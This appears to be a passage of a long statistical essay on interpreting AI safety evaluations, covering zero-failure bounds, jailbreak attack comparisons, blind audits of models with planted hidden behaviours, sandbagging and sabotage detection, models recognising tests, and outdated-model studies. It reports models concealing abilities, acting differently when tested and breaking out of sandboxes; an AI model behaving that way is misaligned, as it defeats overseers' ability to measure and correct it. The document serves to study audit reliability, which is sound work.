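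The gap between a team's success rates on unsafe and safe models matters more than how high they are. If another team would break 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, five failures by that team would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure by the first team. If it broke both kinds equally often, its failures would be no evidence of safety. Papers usually report only one attack success rate, so readers cannot tell these cases apart.

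Kaur invented these rates to illustrate the argument. To measure real ones, a developer would have to try the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability and on one known to lack it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build models with the ability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. The measured detection rate would also be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it recognizes an evaluation.

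Evaluators can also miscount trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert, or at least without using what the first attempt revealed.

### When prompts come in families

The zero-event bound assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template or reword the same request several times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the extra versions add less information than new requests would.

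Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose the 520 prompts consist of 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the prompts provide about as much information as 520/1.9 ≈ 274 independent ones. The upper bound when no harmful output is recorded rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

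This method is rough for rare events. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families and gives a bound of about 0.8% in this example. With either method, the absence of harmful output supports a weaker claim than you would expect from the number of prompts.

The loss can be much larger. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the grouping of questions by passage, the standard error of one model's score tripled, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

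Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same problem. Anthropic reported in 2023 that, on four of 328 prompts, its model Claude 2 gave an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the harm rate per answer, which is the relevant rate for users because they receive single answers.

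### Harmful outputs that appear once in thousands of answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions. When the models answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%, or one question. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Olmo to 17.9%.

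The larger percentages are the chance of at least one harmful answer across many attempts, not the rate of harm per attempt. If a question has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The risk is still tiny for someone who asks once, but it matters more when an attacker can keep trying or when millions of people ask similar questions.

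Comparisons between attacks can also be meaningless when one attack gets more attempts than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which a new way of getting past a model's safety training succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each request and counted as successful if its best attempt worked, while the older method had one attempt. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. Testing more requests would make both percentages more precise but would not make them comparable.

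Ordinary sampling takes many samples to measure very rare outputs. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, then 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. On their tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

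They compared the method's estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per question, leaving out questions where no sample was harmful. The comparison therefore cannot confirm their smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that researchers can only query.

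A related method uses a small test to forecast results at a much larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of a harmful output for each prompt, even when the model refused. The highest of these probabilities rises with the number of prompts, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective one. The increase is close to a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it to larger sets.

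The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the most dangerous single prompt in a variety of settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all the forecasts were too low. For most of these forecasts, they measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence, or of a key word in it, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer was too expensive. Angell and colleagues' method could make that shortcut unnecessary.

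### Real requests and unreliable scoring

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release. Every conclusion from a benchmark that records no harmful output depends on some assumption of this kind. If users make requests that the benchmark leaves out, the bound does not apply to those requests, however many prompts the benchmark has.

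Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but only about 0.06 to the real requests. The lower figure is only weak evidence against the benchmarks, because most of the real requests were ordinary and a benchmark of harmful requests should not resemble them. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

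Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful question in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it was asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". They chose this wording because it had the highest estimate of the 25, so it isn't typical, but a benchmark with only the original question would have missed the problem.

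Other benchmarks make models look more dangerous than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one list of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's rules for only one of ten prompts in the list's category for banned political activity.

Scoring errors can raise or lower the measured harm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that both give harmful outputs half the time, and an AI judge that classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 76% of the harmful outputs and 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%. The measured harm rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the models are equally harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model.

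When the judge flags nothing, the main concern is that it missed harmful outputs. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound after 520 prompts with no flagged output doubles to about 1.1%. Researchers can easily check the few outputs that a judge flags, but they would have to read hundreds of others to find what it missed. The same problem arises in medicine. When a trial records no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

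### Reporting what a benchmark could detect

Researchers seldom choose a benchmark's size with a particular effect in mind. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that they typically inherit it from whatever data set they use. The results are also hard to interpret. In nine public reports on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number tested. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of about 100,000 published results of all kinds lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

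Miller mainly proposes reporting a standard error with every score, allowing for groups of related questions, and calculating power before running a test. *evalci* (2026) provides software for some of these calculations and notes that most evaluations are still published without error bars. But when every score is zero, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the harm rate were known exactly. Developers should report the zero-event bound instead.

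For comparisons, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that a test can reliably distinguish from noise. In one of Miller's examples, sampling more answers to each question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Extra answers can lower it only to a certain point, because they do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

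Kaur's proposed reporting form includes the minimum detectable effect, chosen in advance, and the test's power to detect it. It also covers the exact counts, whether a trial is a prompt or a whole attack, the correlation within families of prompts, the upper bound and the likelihood ratio. Developers already have most of this information, except how often the test detects a model known to be unsafe.

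Some researchers now report what their tests could have missed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, states that one of its analyses had only about 35% power to detect a correlation of 0.4. With 18 models, that analysis could reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more.

The minimum detectable effect is useful only if researchers compare it with an effect that would matter. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how the wording of instructions affects AI judges, calls a comparison underpowered if its minimum detectable effect is larger than the effect it observed. By this standard, 36 of its 87 comparisons were underpowered. But this standard is a form of observed power, so even a very large and precise study would fail it if it found almost no effect. *JudgeSense* also sets 0.02 as the smallest change that would matter in practice, though only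 after seeing the first results. Comparing each minimum detectable effect with 0.02 would have shown which comparisons were too small to detect a change of that size.

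## AI models with hidden behaviours planted for auditors to find

Before releasing an AI model, some developers audit it for hidden aims or habits, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. If the auditors find nothing, the model may have no hidden aims or habits, or the auditors may have missed them. To learn how often auditors miss a hidden behaviour, researchers train one into a model, give the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is, and count how often they find it.

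Planting hidden behaviours in AI models measures how well an audit works, just as planting streaks in data measures how well a test for the hot hand works. The share of planted behaviours that the auditors find is the audit's sensitivity, which corresponds to statistical power. Its false-alarm rate, the share of clean models that they wrongly flag, corresponds to the significance level.

### Four teams and one model

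In 2025, Anthropic ran the first well-known blind study of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers. Reward models have flaws. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to give the answers it had learned reward models prefer, even when these were worse for the user, and not to reveal this aim.

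Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would have found a different behaviour. The study could not measure false alarms because it included no clean model.

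### Automated auditors

A person can audit the same model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can repeat an audit many times from the same starting point. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden aim in the 2025 model 13% of the time, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%. The researchers had used the same model while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

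A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. A third agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers had described to it, and 88% of its attempts produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This task was easier because the agent knew what to look for.

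Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe the largest collection of such models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including deference to users who are wrong, scepticism about AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained each into a model in four ways, making 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right.

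| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus supplying the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

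In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often failed to use them. Extra tools could also hinder the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tools did. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training, and 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and had the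 stronger training. With this second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

The agent's success varied even more between behaviours. Using only chat, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but deference to users in only 17. In one model, it found the scepticism about AI regulation once in 16 attempts with chat alone, and 15 times when it also had the text-continuation tool.

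These differences make the overall rates less certain than the number of investigations suggests. If all 896 investigations with one set of tools were independent, a success rate of 35.5% would have a standard error of 1.6 points. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found others, the 14 behaviours would be the real sample, and the standard error would be about 13 points. The truth lies somewhere in between. (Comparisons between tools are more precise, because every tool faced the same models.)

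The success rates are also not quite sensitivities. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, whereas a developer auditing a new model has to decide whether there is anything to find. The agent had ten guesses at each behaviour, so one that always listed the same ten common faults would be right about some models without learning anything from them.

Planting a behaviour can also fail. *AuditBench* reports that all 56 of its models show their planted behaviour more than the original model does. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller models from the same collection against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six,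 there may have been little to find, and counting this as a miss makes the audit look worse than it is. Leaving those six out makes the audit look better than it is, because the remaining behaviours are the strongest and probably the easiest to notice. The technique under study worked on all seven models that passed, but that result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 65%.

### Audits that include clean models

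Measuring false alarms requires models with nothing planted in them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on two benign models and three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not trained to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

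Someone who decided at random about each model would get all five right at most 3.5% of the time, so the audit evidently works to some extent. But with so few models, its sensitivity could be as low as 37% and its false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misconduct. Even the benign models in this study misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if it had compared them with a released model.

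Auditors did much worse in a blind study at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities. The team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two that concealed abilities and wrongly flagging all three benign models. With more time and the freedom to train the models, it found the one it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. The researchers had given the benign models odd habits to confuse the auditors, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary clean models should be lower. Taylor and colleagues say there were too few models to estimate detection rates.

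Automated checks can cover many more models. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a wrong answer. The detector raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models (25%). These models sort inputs into categories, so this rate may not apply to chatbots.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested a method that looks for an unusual pattern in a model's results across the items of a benchmark. The researchers fixed the false-alarm rate in advance by setting the threshold to flag 10% of 171 genuine models. Among models made to underperform on purpose, the method caught 28 of 31 cases of targeted underperformance but only 11 of 31 cases of uniform underperformance.

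### How far a clean audit should change someone's mind

In this example with invented numbers, an audit finds 60% of planted behaviours and raises false alarms on 10% of clean models. A developer audits a new model, finds nothing, and wants to know how likely the model is to have a hidden behaviour anyway.

The audit finds nothing in 40% of models with a hidden behaviour and in 90% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, so a clean audit cuts the odds of a hidden behaviour by slightly more than half. Suppose the developer thought beforehand that 10% of such models have one. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would give these results:

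| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden behaviour | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 850 models that pass, 40 have a hidden behaviour, so the developer's estimate should fall from 10% to 4.7%. A flag would have justified a larger change, to 40%, because 60 of the 150 flagged models have a hidden behaviour.

The next table shows the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour given a clean audit, for other sensitivities and starting probabilities, with the false-alarm rate still at 10%.

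| Probability before the audit | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 10% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

To bring the probability down from 10% to 1% with a single clean audit, the developer would need a sensitivity of about 92%. Three independent clean audits with a sensitivity of 60% would also be enough. But if the second audit misses exactly the same behaviours as the first and raises the same false alarms, the probability stays at 4.7%. In *AuditBench*, the agent found some behaviours nearly every time and others hardly ever, which suggests that repeated audits with the same tools would be closer to this case than to independence. Changing the tools should therefore help more than repeating the audit.

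At the real detection rates of the method in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a clean result should reduce a 10% suspicion of targeted underperformance to about 1%, but a 10% suspicion of uniform underperformance only to about 7%. A developer who reports only an average sensitivity hides this difference.

The sensitivity is often a rough estimate. Anthropic's agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%. Even if its false-alarm rate were known to be 10%, a clean result could lower a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour to anywhere from 0.8% to 7%.

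### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

All these calculations assume that auditors would find behaviours that arose in ordinary training about as often as they find planted ones. Critics doubt this because researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces in the model. A behaviour that developed gradually, among everything else the model was learning, might be much harder to see.

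Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They gave each small model one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each habit by seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then applied several tools that read a model's internal activity.

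The tools' success varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. One tool, which answers questions about a model's internal activity, identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. The average was only 10.8% when the researchers instead mixed the habit into a stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic, and 16.3% when they trained new models on the answers of altered ones. If the tool never raised false alarms, failing to find a habit would reduce a 10% suspicion that the model has one to about 6% at the highest of these rates, but only to 9% at the lowest.

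These were very small models with trivial habits, and the researchers were testing individual tools rather than whole audits. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a sensitivity measured only on models whose habits were planted by the same method. No method was consistently the easiest or hardest to detect, so researchers cannot simply apply a correction.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models with a planted decision rule, such as when to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models, reducing the quality of their conversation to 86% of normal and making their written reasoning noticeably unnatural. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by a gentler method. One common tool for reading a model's internal activity improved most on the models whose general abilities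 recovered most. In 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the same tool's success was strongly correlated with general knowledge (0.76). These are only correlations, but they suggest that auditors might read an undamaged model with a natural fault more easily than a damaged model with a planted one.

One reply to the critics is to plant each behaviour in many ways, as Szablewski and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend. A cautious developer could then rely on the lowest detection rate instead of the average. Another reply is to check that the altered model is otherwise normal. Wang and colleagues propose testing whether it keeps its knowledge and conversational ability, and whether its reasoning and internal activity still resemble the original model's. They also found that blending the altered model with the original preserved more of its normal abilities.

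Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents noticed that Claude Opus 4's conversations could drift into a state the company called "spiritual bliss". The agents can therefore detect some unplanted behaviours, but this finding does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others they missed.

The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. An audit that misses a crude planted behaviour the model makes no effort to hide would probably miss subtler ones too, but finding the crude behaviour doesn't show how sensitive the audit is to subtler ones.

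### When a model recognises a test

Running more tests reliably helps auditors catch a rare behaviour only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks. At the same rate, 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal the problem. Now suppose that the model identifies 96% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests falls to 0.04 × 2% = 0.08%, and 1,000 tests have a 45% chance of revealing no misbehaviour.

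If a test recorded no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 0.3%, far below the true 2%. Ten thousand tests would very probably record a failure from this model, but no number would be enough if it recognised every test. This error is a bias, like the one in the Cornell shooting experiment.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. It may have changed its behaviour in fewer cases than that, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and carry on as before.

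Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by breaking out of a restricted environment. It used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. With so many scenarios, the margin of error is less than a percentage point, but it does not account for any effect of the model's suspicions.

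Earlier figures were lower, though researchers measured them differently. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported in September 2025 that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. Such counts can miss awareness that a model does not express. TechRadar's *Quand une IA apprend à tricher sans le dire* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness in 7.6% of interactions.

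Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this awareness, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about whether they are in a test heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

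Developers can find the direction of the bias by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as OpenAI did. Blind audits could measure the problem more directly by planting a behaviour that disappears when the model suspects a test. Treutlein and colleagues list this as future work. Their three saboteurs were not trained to behave that way, so an audit's success with them cannot show how often it would catch a model that was.

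## Studies that conclude AI cannot do a task

Researchers often give an AI system a task, see it fail, and conclude that AI cannot do it. They may be right, but they might also see a failure when AI can do the task, because they gave the system too few attempts, set it up badly, tested an old model, or used a scoring method that ignored partial success. Collecting more data solves only the first problem.

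### Ten failures in a row

Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The table gives the chance of seeing no success in other cases.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 150 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 47% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

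Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate up to 26%. The rule of three gives 30%, but it is too rough for so few attempts. The ten failures are also very weak evidence against a success rate of 2%. Someone who initially thought a 2% success rate and complete inability were equally likely should still give the 2% rate a 45% chance.

Whether a 2% success rate matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a user could run the model 200 times and have a 98% chance of getting at least one correct proof. A 2% success rate is useless for driving a car.

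The attempts also have to be able to produce different answers. Researchers can switch off the randomness in a model's choice of words to make their results reproducible, but the model then gives nearly the same answer every time, and ten runs provide little more information than one.

### More attempts with the same weak set-up

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that researchers use to draw out what an AI system can do. Suppose a model solves 2% of problems given only the question, but 40% when it can also run code and check its own work. A researcher who tests it without tools on 50 problems might see one success, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 11%. With 100 successes on 5,000 problems, the interval shrinks to between 1.6% and 2.4%.

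Her estimate of how well the model does without tools is now very precise. If she presents it as the model's ability, she is wrong by 38 percentage points, and the narrow interval makes the mistake more convincing. More attempts cannot correct this, just as testing more Cornell players with 100 shots each would not have corrected their hit rates after streaks.

Weak elicitation can hide most of what a model can do. With a strong set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 80.8% of the real software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that nine downgrades, such as an older model, no reasoning mode and no tools, would together reduce this to 9.9%. The true loss could be quite different, because only three of the nine steps come from comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those comparisons also changes the model. The calculation also multiplies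 the losses together as if they were independent, although good prompting might make up for missing tools.

The people using a model can also limit what it achieves. The biology trial, for example, measured what novices achieved with the models rather than the most the models could offer.

### Scoring that counts only complete success

Counting only complete successes can hide progress on a long task. If a task has ten steps and one failed step ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task in 0.1% of attempts. At 70% per step it completes 2.8%, and ten attempts would still have a 75% chance of showing no success. At 90% per step it completes 35%. The success rate per step rises by 20 points each time, but a researcher who records only whether the model finished would probably miss the first improvement and be surprised by the second.

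Recording how far each attempt gets would show both. But partial credit can overstate a model's ability. A model that always fails at the last step cannot do the task, even if it scores 90%.

### The models that academic papers test

Gringras and Salahshoor's main concern is that academic papers test old models. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, for language model papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They kept 18,574 of 112,303 records, choosing papers that evaluated a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and also read the full text of 4,766. Gringras and Salahshoor classified a sample themselves to check its work.

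Gringras and Salahshoor measured how outdated the models in each paper were with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available when its researchers ran their tests, minus the score of the best model they tested. The median gap was 10.45 points, slightly less than a typical step between two generations of the same model (about 12 points), and it was growing by about 4 points a year. In 9% of the papers from 2025, the best model was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of those papers listed it only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5.

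The gap is significantly above zero, with a p-value too small for Gringras and Salahshoor's software to represent. This result means very little, because the best available model can hardly score below the one in the paper. The size of the gap is more informative, but it is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52. Researchers who report the date may take more care over which model they use, so that figure could be too low for the other papers.

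Gringras and Salahshoor judged elicitation by what each paper reported. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full texts on such models reported whether it was switched on, and 5.6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Thirty-six of 3,052 papers (1.2%) described every setting that applied. Readers can therefore rarely judge the elicitation, but some researchers may have used the best settings without mentioning them, so these figures don't measure how often it was weak.

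An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, not just the models studied. The odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers with three problems: a model at least 12 points behind, weak or unreported elicitation, and a conclusion about AI in general with no comparison to human performance. In the fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. The figure was 36.8% when either a general conclusion or a missing comparison was enough to count as the third problem.

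They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. After adjustment for field and year, the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available (95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away). This is good evidence against the expected effect, because even 0.20 points is tiny compared with a median gap of 10. Misclassified conclusions could have hidden part of a real difference, but if they hid half of it, the 0.20-point limit would rise to only about 0.4 points.

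An outdated model weakens a negative conclusion more than a positive one. If GPT-4 could do a task in 2023, its successors almost certainly can too, but if it failed, readers learn little about whether its successors would. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many of the reported failures would still occur with a newer model. To make papers easier to interpret, they propose a 13-item checklist that covers details such as the exact model, test date, reasoning mode and tools.

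### ARC-AGI-3 in March and November

A negative result can also go out of date quickly, even when researchers test the best models available. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

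The March score was strong evidence that the models of that month could not solve most of the puzzles in the standard set-up, because a model that could would not have scored under 1% through bad luck. But it was not evidence of a lasting limit on AI, and that reading turned out to be wrong within eight months.

The March results also did not show what those models could have done in a better set-up. In November, adapting the set-up raised one model's score by almost 30 points, so elicitation clearly mattered. But it cannot explain most of the change since March, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70 points more than the earlier models on the standard set-up. A weaker model might also have gained much less from the adapted set-up.

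### Google DeepMind's search for a research speed-up

AI companies have begun to ask whether AI is speeding up their own research. If it is, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, lists among its findings: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." "End-to-end" refers to the whole research process. The report also finds that some parts are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

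The evidence included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, and an internal index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant.

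DeepMind's best estimate was therefore a speed-up of 30%, not zero. To find what size of speed-up the index could have revealed, we need the standard error of the difference. If DeepMind used a two-sided test at the 5% level, a non-significant difference of 0.027 points must be less than 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is then at least

0.027/1.96 ≈ 0.014 points a month

For 80% power, an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is at least 0.039 points a month, or a 42% speed-up. The index would probably have missed anything smaller. The 95% confidence interval must also extend to at least 0.054 points a month, or a 59% speed-up. Both figures use the minimum standard error, and a larger one would mean the index was less sensitive.

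The index results are no stronger evidence for no speed-up than for a speed-up as large as 59%. The estimate of 30% is equally far from both, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the data are equally probable under either. They are more probable if the true speed-up is 30%.

Capability indexes can show larger changes if they cover enough time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. DeepMind, by contrast, had only about six months of data after its dividing date.

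Even with more data, the index would not isolate AI's contribution to progress. Extra computing power can also speed up progress, and DeepMind cited that and higher investment as the reasons Argon scored above the trend. On the other hand, if improvements are getting harder to find, AI could make researchers much more productive without the index rising any faster. The benchmarks may also be unrepresentative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify.

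DeepMind's other figures show that automation is increasing, but not how much time it saves overall. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, and the share of code changes handled entirely by AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities. *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (Mint, 2026) adds that he credited self-improvement with the faster pace of development. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) points out that he did not say how large the effect was.

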